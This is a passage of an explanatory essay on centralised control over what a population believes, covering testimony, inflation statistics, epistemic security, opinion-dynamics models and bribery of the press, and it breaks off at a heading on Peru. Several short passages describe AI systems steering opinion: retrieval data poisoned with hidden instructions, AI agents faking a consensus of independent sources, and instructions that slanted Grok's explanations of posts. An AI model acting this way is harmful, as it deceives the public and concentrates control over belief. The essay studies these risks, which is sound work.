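# Centralised control over what a population believes, as a catastrophic risk

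## What does it mean to control what a population takes to be true?

Centralised control over belief is the power of one actor, or a few acting together, to decide what most of a population's trusted sources say. That actor could be a government, a media owner or a company whose software answers people's questions. Some writers count this power among the global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do grave harm across the whole world, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. People learn most of what they know from others and can check very little of it, so these writers argue that whoever decides what those others say can steer what a society does.

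The inflation rate shows how much people depend on others for what they believe. At the start of November 2026, the latest annual figure for the United States was 3.7 percent, for September, according to The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026). No shopper could have worked that out alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal statistics agency, collects prices in 75 urban areas from about 22,000 shops, hospitals and other businesses and about 6,000 housing units, according to its *CPI News Release Technical Note*. It then weights each price change by how much households spend on the item. The weights come from a separate survey of household spending, and the bureau uses the census to choose where to collect prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index*. The citizen sees only a number in a news report,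 and relies on a journalist who got it from the bureau.

When the October 2026 inflation figures came out on 10 November, Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, reported a monthly rise of 0.4 percent but no annual rate. There was no October 2025 price level to compare with, because that autumn's federal shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices. In *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the bureau explains that it did not collect the prices afterwards because doing so would have been costly and the answers might have been inaccurate. For its internal calculations it carried old prices forward under a rule already in its handbook, partly because a last-minute judgement "could have been perceived as manipulating the data unscientifically".

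Unions and employers write the figure into wage agreements, the Federal Reserve watches it when setting interest rates, and Cameron attributes much of the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to worry about prices. Everyone could see that October's figure was missing because the bureau printed a dash in its tables, but they could not have recognised a false figure just by looking at it.

Philosophers call what people learn by being told *testimony*, and Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, argued that little knowledge would exist without it. People rely on others' word for the shape of the earth and their own birthdays, and a chemist running an experiment still trusts the labels on the bottles. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers agree testimony is an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when a listener can learn from it.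 Better education would not remove this dependence because, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, no one has the time, mental capacity or means to master every subject.

Listeners still choose whom to believe. Lipton cites the philosopher John Locke's list of things to weigh: the informant's integrity and purpose, the number and skill of the witnesses, whether the parts of the story agree, and whether anyone testifies to the contrary. Even the Royal Society, the English scientific academy whose motto means "on no man's word", relied on testimony in the 17th century. Its members mostly believed gentlemen, reasoning that a free man had no motive to lie.

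Centralised control defeats the checks people use to judge testimony, such as counting the witnesses, seeing whether they agree, and listening for anyone who contradicts them. When one actor supplies all the witnesses, a false claim can pass every one of these checks, so careful people can be deceived even though they follow sensible rules.

### Terms

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. *Collective epistemics* are the processes by which a society finds out, checks, shares and acts on what is true. For inflation, these range from collecting prices in supermarkets to setting interest rates at the central bank. A *source of truth* is any person, institution or system whose statements many people accept without checking, whether or not those statements are accurate.

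*Capture* means gaining control of a source while its audience still trusts it as independent. A censor who takes over a newspaper gains little if its readers stop trusting it. Pressure on a source is not enough to count as capture. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records that President Trump dismissed the head of the statistics bureau in August 2025 over job figures he called "rigged". Capture would have required the bureau to shape later figures to suit the president and the public to keep believing them.

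*Pluralism* is the existence of many sources that differ in owner, method and evidence, so that they do not share the same errors. Different owners are not enough, because fifty newspapers that all print the bureau's inflation figure are in effect one source on inflation, and they will all be wrong if the bureau is wrong. Statisticians call it *correlated error* when people are wrong for the same reason, so that adding more opinions does not correct the mistake.

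### Three routes to control

An actor can gain control by holding the few sources on which most people rely. Purchase and law are the familiar ways to concentrate sources, but audiences can also concentrate them by drifting towards whatever is convenient. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, expect a similar concentration if most people come to rely on AI agents that learned from overlapping data and pursue similar objectives. Societies would then gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in fewer ways. This could happen without anyone steering it, but anyone who wanted control would have fewer sources to take over. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, uses "epistemic capture or lock-in" for a related danger in journalism, content moderation and opinion polling. He argues that as AI systems shape more of what the public knows, public knowledge may increasingly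 become a by-product of earlier AI output.

Someone can manipulate what sources say without changing how many there are or what they are called. Bribes, threats and planted documents are old ways to do this. A newer one is to insert false data or hidden instructions into the material that an AI system retrieves before it answers. Marchal and colleagues also describe AI agents that could together generate content that seems to come from several independent sources, creating a false consensus. This would mislead readers who check a claim by comparing accounts.

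*Automated persuasion* is the use of AI systems to change people's beliefs or behaviour through conversation or generated content. It bypasses established sources and works on individuals. Human canvassers can do the same, but each can hold only one conversation at a time. Targets may check what they are told against other sources, so automated persuasion works best on people who trust no other source.

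A regulator who counted media owners would notice concentrated ownership, but would probably miss the manipulation of nominally independent outlets and would not see private conversations. A single product can also combine these three routes. An *AI assistant* (a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that people use for answers and advice) may have a vast audience, its maker or an intruder can alter its answers, and each user consults it in private.

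### From censorship to epistemic security

The worry is much older than the technology. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they are infallible and denies everyone else the chance to discover they were wrong. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the state controls the historical record. Clerks rewrite old newspapers, and when the government cuts the chocolate ration to twenty grams, the news soon reports crowds giving thanks that it has *risen* to twenty. Hannah Arendt observed in her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) that facts are more fragile than theorems, because people can rediscover a lost theorem but not a lost fact. She also thought that constant lying would leave people unable to believe anything, rather than convinced of the lie.

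*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into risk research under the name *epistemic security*. It defines a society as epistemically secure if it can reliably fend off threats to the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. Its evidence came from workshops in which participants worked through six invented crises, including a global health emergency, a state campaign of fake news, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, participants mapped who could interfere with whom, and where someone might step in. All six are listed in *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where some of the work took place.

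Epistemic security has since become a broader and more practical concept. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines it as a society's "collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a guide for supporters of independent media, distinguishes the stability of the system that produces knowledge, which it calls epistemic security, from the quality of content, which it calls information integrity. A country whose published figures are all correct would therefore still be insecure if one official could change them all.

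Workshops of this kind produce plausible chains of events but don't estimate how likely they are. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) credits earlier exercises with anticipating communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the 2024 riots in Southport, England. This is some evidence that the exercises can anticipate real crises, but anyone who lists many plausible crises will see some of them happen.

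### Control and fragmentation

Centralised control matters most when it leads everyone to believe the same wrong thing. Research on epistemic security has mostly been about a different problem, *fragmentation*, in which people share no facts from which to act together. *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* sets out four themes: adversaries and "blunderers" interfere with decisions more easily than before, attention is spread thin, insular communities reject unwelcome information, and people struggle to judge which sources deserve trust. None of these requires an actor who controls most sources.

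Fragmentation causes harm. Seger recounts that before the Southport riots, officials were slow to report on an act of violence, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime and fed incitement against Muslims and migrants. In 2019, customers withdrew money from Metro Bank, which was solvent, after false rumours spread on WhatsApp. A falling share price had made the rumours somewhat more believable. In both cases, early information from a single trusted source might have helped.

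CSER warned that, with problems like these, "a solution to one might exacerbate another". It suggests, for example, penalties for knowingly spreading false information, fines for news organisations that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for responsible sources. All of these require somebody to rule on what is false or who is responsible. They could reduce confusion in a country with honest regulators, but anyone who later captured the regulator would gain a means of centralised control that the public already trusted. Having more sources with more owners would make control harder, but it would also divide attention further and let each community settle on an outlet that tells it what it wants to hear.

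Some measures may avoid the trade-off. Digital signatures, which Seger recommends, let a reader confirm who issued a statement without anyone ruling on whether it is true.

The two conditions can also occur together. Marchal and colleagues expect that AI agents could make public knowledge more uniform and could also isolate individual users from any unfamiliar view. If a country were split into two camps, each relying on one captured source, the camps would share no common facts and each would have very little means of correcting its own errors.

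### The argument in premises

The case for treating centralised control as a catastrophic risk comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Societies avert disasters by noticing their errors and correcting them in time. The test is how mass false belief could lead to catastrophe; the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for one, has argued that AI persuasion tools could open such a path.
2. Correction needs sources that no one actor controls. This depends on whether reliance on one source weakens a group's judgement, and whether many independent sources protect a society.
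3. One actor, or a few acting together, can attain control of most trusted sources. Here the questions are how actors capture sources and whether any source is immune, what AI assistants change, and how far control of the media and automated persuasion really move belief.
4. Therefore centralised control is a catastrophic risk. Its size is a matter for comparison with weapons, where the security scholar Herbert Lin claims parity with nuclear arms, and it also depends on which institutional safeguards work.

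In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to crises is rising. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) A country could therefore keep all its present newspapers, agencies and habits and still fall short. This supports the premise about averting disasters, without assuming that the present state of public knowledge is dire or that threats will get much worse. But the argument does not require a central controller, so it does not support the claim that control is attainable.

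The premise about correction requires that nobody can silence the person who finds a mistake. A single source can meet this requirement, so it is not necessarily a controlled one. Americans have one official inflation figure, for example, but errors in it can come to light because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its methods and margins of error, and outsiders are free to collect their own prices.

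The list supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. Control may be attainable without being likely, and it does catastrophic damage only if it lasts long enough for some very large error to go uncorrected. A ruler might also deceive the public while keeping accurate statistics for private use. The conclusion therefore requires either that the private statistics also become unreliable, or that rulers correct their worst mistakes only when an informed public forces them to.

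### How researchers measure persuasion

Whether control is attainable depends partly on how much a message can change belief, and researchers report their answers in a few standard terms.

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives a message, then compare the beliefs of people who received it with those of people who didn't. Because chance decided who received the message, a difference too large to be luck must come from the message rather than from the kind of people who seek it out.

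A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If 40 percent of the comparison group agree with a claim and 44 percent of those who read the message do, the message raised agreement by 4 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 10 percent.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, so researchers can use it to compare surveys that have different answer scales. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle to a position beyond about 58 percent of the others.

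## Why does reliance on one source weaken a group's judgement?

A group can be more accurate than any of its members, because mistakes people make for different reasons tend to cancel out. When people rely on the same bad source, they tend to make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out. Mathematical models show how few people have to share a bad source to make a reliable group unreliable. The claim that societies need sources no single actor controls starts from this effect.

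### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is better than one half. It also assumes that the members are independent, which means that learning whether one of them was right gives no clue to whether another was. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

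If 101 people each independently have a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether inflation rose last year, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. Adding up these probabilities from k = 51 to k = 101 gives a 97.9 percent chance that the majority is right, compared with 60 percent for each person alone.

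Now suppose that some of the 101 stop judging for themselves and repeat a captured source that is always wrong. A correct majority still takes 51 votes, all from people who still judge for themselves. If 11 people repeat the source, the majority is right 77.5 percent of the time. If 21 do, this falls to 28.6 percent. If 31 do, it falls to 1.7 percent, even though on average 42 of the other 70 people still get the answer right.

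An honest source also makes a group's judgement worse if enough people copy it. Suppose the source is right 60 percent of the time, like everyone else. Its copiers help little when it is right, because the group would probably have been right without them, but when it is wrong they do as much damage as the followers of a captured source.

| People who copy the source | Majority is right if the source is always wrong | Majority is right if the source is right 60% of the time |
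|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 11 | 77.5% | 91% |
| 21 | 28.6% | 71% |
| 31 | 1.7% | 61% |
| 101 | 0% | 60% |

If all 101 people copy the honest source, the group is exactly as accurate as that source. If 31 people copy it, the group is only slightly more accurate than the source.

A captured source can therefore make the majority wrong even when less than half the group repeats it. If a share c of a large group repeats the source's false answer, and everyone else is independently right with probability p, correct votes make up about (1 − c)p of the total. They fall below half when c is greater than 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is one person in six if the others are right 60 percent of the time, and three in eight if they are right 80 percent of the time. Above the threshold, enlarging the group makes the majority more likely to be wrong, until it is almost certain to be.

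The example is harsher than real life, because a source that was wrong about everything would soon lose its audience. A controller would do better to be accurate on most subjects and lie about a few. The example's figures would still apply to those few subjects.

Secret ballots don't guarantee independent judgements. Voters who never meet can still make the same mistakes if something influences them all, such as a lying witness, a shared method or a hot courtroom (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in court and on many expert panels. Jurors must infer guilt or innocence from the same body of evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

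People who share the same evidence may well judge it independently of each other. But for the theorem to apply on that basis, each person must also be right more often than not whatever the evidence is, and this fails when the evidence misleads. The encyclopedia concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is untenable, but it is more sympathetic to the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable. Misleading evidence usually arises by accident, but someone who takes control of a source can produce it on purpose, on a subject of their choosing.

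### Repeated averaging

In a vote, each opinion counts once. In everyday life people hear each other's opinions again and again and adjust their own. The statistician Morris DeGroot described this process in 1974 with a simple rule:

b(t+1) = T b(t)

Here b(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, and T is a table of trust. The entry in row i and column j is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion, and each row adds to 1. Suppose Ana thinks inflation is 2 percent and Ben thinks it is 6 percent, and each gives three quarters of the weight to their own opinion and one quarter to the other's. After one round their estimates are 3 and 5 percent, after two rounds they are 3.5 and 4.5 percent, and over time both approach 4 percent.

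If a chain of attention connects everyone to everyone else, and opinions don't cycle forever, society ends up with one opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of what people believed at the start, and each person's weight in it is their *influence*. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that a society reaches the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Each person's initial error enters the final opinion in proportion to their influence, so the errors average out unless someone's influence stays large, in which case that person's error remains.

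People gain influence when influential people trust them. Jackson and Golub's extended abstract of the same work compares this to how Google ranks a website by the importance of the sites that link to it.

Reliance on one broadcaster can distort a group's judgement even if the broadcaster is honest. Suppose each person repeatedly averages their own opinion with the broadcaster's, while the broadcaster gives equal weight to everyone's. In a society of n people, the broadcaster's influence on the final opinion is n/(3n − 2), which approaches one third as n grows. If inflation is really 4 percent, the public's guesses scatter evenly around 4, and the broadcaster starts out believing 7, everyone in a large society will end up believing about 5. Adding more people doesn't remove the error, because the broadcaster's influence never falls below one third.

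A small group can have the same effect as one person. Golub and Jackson show that a society fails to reach the truth if and only if some group of limited size keeps a substantial share of everyone else's attention however large the society becomes. The attention can be indirect. A news agency that the public never reads can still have great influence if every newspaper reprints its reports. They also found that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right.

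The averaging rule is naive because people who follow it don't ask where an opinion came from. Someone who hears the broadcaster's figure from ten friends treats it as ten pieces of evidence, while a perfectly rational listener would count it once. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of social networks, describes this error as "over counting" the information of some individuals.

### A source that never updates

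The error in the example was smaller because the broadcaster listened to the public. Suppose instead that a source always reports the same figure, h, and that everyone gives it a weight of w and divides the remaining weight between their own opinion and other people's. In each round, the largest gap between anyone's opinion and h shrinks to at most 1 − w times its previous size. Even if w is only 5 percent, the gap halves within 14 rounds and falls below a tenth of its original size within 45. Everyone's opinion eventually converges on h, however accurate it was at the start.

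The result is the same if only a few people hear the source directly and everyone else listens to them through some chain of acquaintances, as long as no other source also refuses to change its view.

With two such sources, reporting h₁ and h₂ and receiving weights w₁ and w₂ from everyone, opinions stop moving when b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)b. Solving for b gives

b = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂)/(w₁ + w₂)

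Suppose an honest statistics agency reports inflation of 4 percent and gets 6 percent of everyone's attention, while a captured channel reports 10 percent and gets 2 percent. If people average the two figures, weighted by attention, they will believe inflation is 5.5 percent. One honest source can stop a captured source from setting everyone's belief, but it doesn't remove the error. Because the average depends on the ratio of attention between the two sources, it would stay at 5.5 percent if both lost nine tenths of their attention. A controller can therefore gain as much by discrediting a rival as by winning over listeners.

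Competition between two sources can fragment opinion if neither revises its views in response to others. People who divide their trust between the two in different proportions settle on different opinions and may disagree forever. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that lasting disagreement of this kind is common in models of stubborn agents.

Some of the weakness comes from the averaging rule itself. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) proposes an equally simple rule meant to withstand people who don't follow it. Under this rule, people round their opinions to a coarse scale, so a small pull from a stubborn source can disappear in the rounding.

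### AI that rewrites what people say

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that mediate communication between people, for example by polishing their social media posts. The researchers first tested whether such systems change the opinions expressed in the posts. They had nine language models from five families draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning, and used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

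All the models pushed opinions in particular directions. Gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model, moved the posts it improved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. Their errors were therefore correlated even though their owners were different, and someone who switched to a competitor's product would often get the same slant.

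The researchers then put the AI system into a model of opinion in which people never entirely abandon the view they started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Person i's next opinion is a mixture of their original opinion, xᵢ(0), and what they hear from their neighbours. Their *stubbornness*, λᵢ, is the weight they keep on the original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to neighbour j, and f is the change the AI system makes to an opinion as it passes from one person to another.

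In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν. The AI system leaves the opinion ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards it, more strongly when m is small. The researchers compare it to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and has a fixed opinion. Its listeners still give some weight to their own starting opinions.

If the AI system edited everyone's original opinion once and nobody talked afterwards, the average would move by (1 − m) times the distance between ν and the average opinion. This is the one-off bias. When people do talk, and all are equally stubborn and exert as much influence as they receive, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

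(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

A mild AI system with m = 0.9 moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards ν. If people keep half the weight on their original opinion (a stubbornness of 0.5), the multiplier is 0.9, so conversation slightly weakens the bias. The multiplier rises to 1.9 at a stubbornness of 0.3 and 4.7 at 0.1. As stubbornness approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 10, which would bring everyone all the way to ν.

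Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million connections, using the changes Gemma had made to posts. Some users, the adopters, let the AI system edit everything they wrote, and the rest never used it. As the share of adopters rose, average opinion on abortion moved further in the direction of Gemma's bias. When 60 percent of users were adopters, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when people were less stubborn, and largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI system favoured the smaller side.

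The figure of 8.9 is the maximum over a range of settings, and it multiplies the one-off bias, so a very small bias could still lead to only a small shift. The simulated users also had fixed habits, whereas real people might notice that an edited post overstates their view and tone it down, or stop using the feature. The researchers call for a large study on a real platform.

ν matters most to anyone who wants control, and a company can influence it. X has a feature in which the AI assistant Grok explains users' posts. The same researchers ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, and Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

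### AI that learns from its own audience

The AI system that Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues added to DeGroot's model has no opinion of its own. It mixes a weighted average of people's current beliefs with its previous output, and people then give the result some weight. This resembles a chatbot whose makers keep retraining it on text that people wrote after consulting it. The researchers measured how far society's final belief was from the simple average of everyone's initial information, which is the best estimate available when everyone is equally well informed.

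In one model, society consists of a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly among themselves. Even without AI, this gives the majority too much influence. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups, it has 67 percent of the people but about 76 percent of the influence. An AI system could correct this by giving the minority's views extra weight. But its designers won't know exactly how segregated society is or who relies on the system, so they need weights that help across a range of conditions. Such weights exist if the system updates slowly enough, but there are essentially none if it updates too fast, because it keeps relearning distortions that it has just helped to spread.

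This system starts from what the population believes, so updating slowly keeps it closer to what people knew before they began to echo it. The danger of a source that never updates is different, because such a source adds a fixed opinion of its own.

Training data that over-represents the majority makes the problem worse. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, a system that gives it more than four fifths of the training weight always takes society further from the truth than having no system. Favouring the minority doesn't reliably help. In the case analysed, where people rely on the system only lightly, it improved learning at moderate levels of segregation but harmed it when segregation was very low or very high.

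The model's most relevant result for pluralism is that replacing several specialised systems with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Each group in the model has first-hand information about a different topic, and a single set of training weights can't favour the right experts on every topic. Specialised systems improve learning on every topic, provided that each one learns from the group that knows its topic.

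### Knowledge collapse

The models above take people's initial knowledge as given. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines what happens to the supply of knowledge when people can get good answers without having to learn. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. But the doctor's reward comes from treating the patient, so doctors have no private incentive to maintain this shared knowledge.

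In slightly simplified notation, the common stock changes as follows:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + gIe(t)) + d

A group's general knowledge becomes more precise when each person puts more effort into learning, when more people pool what they learn, and when each unit of effort adds more. It becomes less precise as the world changes and old knowledge becomes less useful. An AI system that gives accurate advice about particular cases reduces the effort people put into learning, because they no longer need to work as hard. General knowledge then declines, which makes effort even less rewarding, since knowledge about a case is worth little to someone who doesn't understand the general principles.

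The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4 percent, better AI advice lowers general knowledge but doesn't trap society with none. If effort falls by more than 4 percent, society can end up in either of two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. The more accurate the advice, the more knowledge society must start with to avoid ending up with none. Beyond a certain accuracy, only the state with no knowledge remains, which the researchers call complete collapse.

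They also find that, under a technical condition on how much people know about their own cases, more accurate AI advice improves welfare only up to a point. Beyond that, the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. They suggest that a regulator might deliberately add noise to the advice. In their basic model, pooling what people learn more widely always helps.

This model is relevant to control over beliefs even though nobody in it wants such control. People who no longer learn for themselves would find it harder to notice when a source they depend on has started to mislead them.

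It is much less clear whether anything like collapse is likely. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort, although the result depends on it. The best evidence they find comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, or may be spending the time they save on harder problems that also add to public knowledge. The mechanism would fail if most of them were working on such problems.

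The basic model also assumes that AI systems add nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar allow AI systems to contribute, the state with no general knowledge becomes one with a small amount. In the model, each generation consists of identical people who all choose the same effort, and no older generation lives alongside them. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including an older generation would change the model's main results about stability.

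### How real people differ from the models

The most important difference between DeGroot's model and real life is that real people keep observing the world. In the model, they receive information once, at the start, and then learn only from each other. Suppose instead that in every round people also give a weight v to direct observation of the truth, θ. The truth then acts as a second source that never changes, and belief settles at (wh + vθ)/(w + v), where w is the weight people give the captured source and h is what it claims. If they trust observation as much as the captured source, they end up halfway between the lie and the truth. If they can't observe the matter at all, v is zero and they believe the lie. A captured source is therefore much more dangerous on the national inflation rate or a distant war than on the price of milk.

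In these models, the weight a person gives each source is also fixed, but real people change whom they trust. A listener who catches a source lying can stop listening, so a controller who wants to keep listeners has to lie sparingly or make the lies hard to check. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues leave for future research a model in which people can adjust how much they rely on each AI system.

Experiments suggest that people are naive in roughly the way the models assume. Jackson and Golub cite an experiment with networks of three people, who learned from each other fairly well in some situations but were poor at judging repeated statements and information of uncertain origin. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reports a larger test, in which people in networks of 40 made guesses one after another and could each see some of the earlier guesses. In 130 sparse networks, where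 they had a 25 percent chance of seeing any given earlier guess, the last fifth of participants were right 12.6 percent more often than people who saw no one else's guesses. In 130 dense networks, where the chance was 75 percent, the gain was only 5.7 percent. Seeing more guesses helped less, as expected if people treat guesses that echo each other as separate evidence. The results also fit a mixture of naive people and people who ignore everyone else, and the latter would help protect a group from a captured source.

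Better reasoning would not entirely solve the problem of relying on one source. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) examines people trying to follow a truth that keeps changing. If everyone's private information is of the same kind, their learning falls short of the best possible in every network, however many neighbours they have. They come close only when their neighbours' information is both independent and different in kind. Differences in method and evidence therefore matter even among independent sources.

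The models can show which way a shared source pushes a group, but not how far it would push a real one. That depends on weights that researchers have to measure, for instance in experiments on AI persuasion. The sources in these models are also cruder than a skilled propagandist. Models of scientific communities show that a propagandist can mislead people by publicising only the true findings that suit the cause.

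## How are trusted sources captured, and is any source immune?

The models of group judgement assume that a source has already been captured. In practice, someone has to take the source over and keep its audience from noticing. How hard this is, and how long the control lasts, vary greatly between a television channel, an online encyclopedia and a statistics office.

### The means of capture

The most direct way to capture a trusted source is to buy it. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) describes how Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief in the 1990s, used bribes to undermine the opposition parties, the courts and the press. He put about $3 million into one television channel for 27 percent of its shares, and gave a newspaper director $1 million, ostensibly to buy a controlling block of the paper.

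Readers can often find out who owns a newspaper, so buying one is risky for a controller who wants it to look independent. Paying the existing owner leaves the ownership unchanged, and the payment need not be in cash. A government can buy advertising, forgive taxes or favour the owner's other businesses. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) gives the example of Italy, where until 2003 the group that made FIAT cars controlled two of the top three national newspapers. Italian governments could help the group by limiting car imports from Asia or subsidising new cars, and neither newspaper was known for challenging the government of the day.

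If an owner refuses money, a government can use the law. Baruch Ivcher, a naturalised Peruvian, owned most of Channel 2, the country's second-largest television channel. In 1997 the channel began broadcasting investigations of the intelligence service and of Montesinos's unexplained income. The Interior Ministry revoked Ivcher's citizenship. Because the law barred foreigners from owning a channel, a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later told a reporter that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Constitutional guarantees offer limited protection against such methods. Russia's 1993 constitution prohibits censorship, yet Besley and Prat note that state-controlled companies came to own all the national broadcasters.

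Choosing a source's staff can be cheaper than bribing them. A 1995 reform in Peru created "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73 percent of the judiciary. The takeovers of Croatian Wikipedia and Argentina's statistics institute also depended on appointments.

A controller can even leave the staff alone and control the material they work with. Reporters need access to politicians, so a government can reward silence with interviews. Statisticians need prices, and *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that before Argentina's government took over the statistics institute, it pressed the staff to use official controlled prices even for goods that shops did not have on sale. Text planted in the material that AI assistants use can mislead them in the same way.

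### What it costs to silence the press

Besley and Prat calculate the price of capture in a model of an election. The politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't yet tell which. If the politician is bad, all n news outlets obtain proof of it with probability q. Outlets can suppress proof but can't invent it. Each outlet that publishes it earns a/m in audience revenue, where m is the number of outlets that publish. If even one outlet publishes, all voters find out and the politician loses office.

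Staying in office is worth r to the politician, who can pay outlets to keep quiet. Secret payments are awkward and risky, so the politician spends τ dollars for every dollar that reaches an outlet.

It might seem that an outlet would accept its ordinary share of the revenue, a/n. But the politician gains nothing unless every outlet keeps quiet, so an outlet that receives an offer can infer that the politician is buying all the others too. By refusing, it would become the only outlet with the story and earn the whole of a. Every outlet therefore holds out for a, and silence costs the politician

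n × τ × a

The politician pays if this is less than r.

Suppose that an exclusive story is worth $10 million to an outlet, that office is worth $70 million to a politician, and that the politician must spend $2 to deliver $1 to an outlet. If five independent outlets all published the story, each would earn only $2 million. But each demands $10 million to keep quiet, because it would have an exclusive if the other four stayed silent. Silencing each outlet therefore costs the politician $20 million. Buying all five would cost $100 million, which is more than office is worth, so the press stays free.

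Now suppose one owner buys all five outlets. If this owner refuses the bribe, the five outlets publish and earn $10 million between them. The owner therefore accepts $10 million, which costs the politician $20 million. Readers still see five titles, but silencing them now costs four fifths less, which the politician can easily afford. Four separate owners would cost $80 million to bribe and would remain free, while three would cost $60 million and be captured. Adding titles gives no protection unless it also adds owners who decide independently.

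The form of ownership also matters. If the owners also build roads, the politician can pay them through an ordinary-looking public contract. If this reduced τ from 2 to 1, bribing even five separate owners would cost only $50 million, and the politician would do it. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless something guarantees their independence, and highest for private companies with many shareholders.

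High start-up costs also make capture easier. New outlets enter as long as their expected revenue, qa/m, covers the cost of setting up. If there is an even chance of proof and setting up costs $1 million, the market can support five outlets. At $2 million, audience revenue can support only two, which is few enough for the politician to buy.

Having many outlets also gives little protection if few of them can investigate. When outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, a politician who wants to suppress a story has to pay only those that find it. Silencing the press in a country with fifty newspapers but only two capable investigative teams could cost little more than in a country with two newspapers.

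Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the state owned at least 30 percent of the leading newspapers' market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five newspapers had more than three quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3. Corruption was also worse in both groups. This fits the model, but rulers who are already entrenched may also be more able to take over newspapers, and Besley and Prat don't treat the comparison as evidence of causation.

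Besley and Prat's model explains how a government can keep people ignorant, but not how it can make them believe something false. Outlets in the model can't lie, and voters who hear nothing re-elect the politician only because they have no reason to expect better from a challenger. The model also assumes that a single outlet can inform everyone, which can be tested against the case of Peru.

### Peru: bribes with receipts

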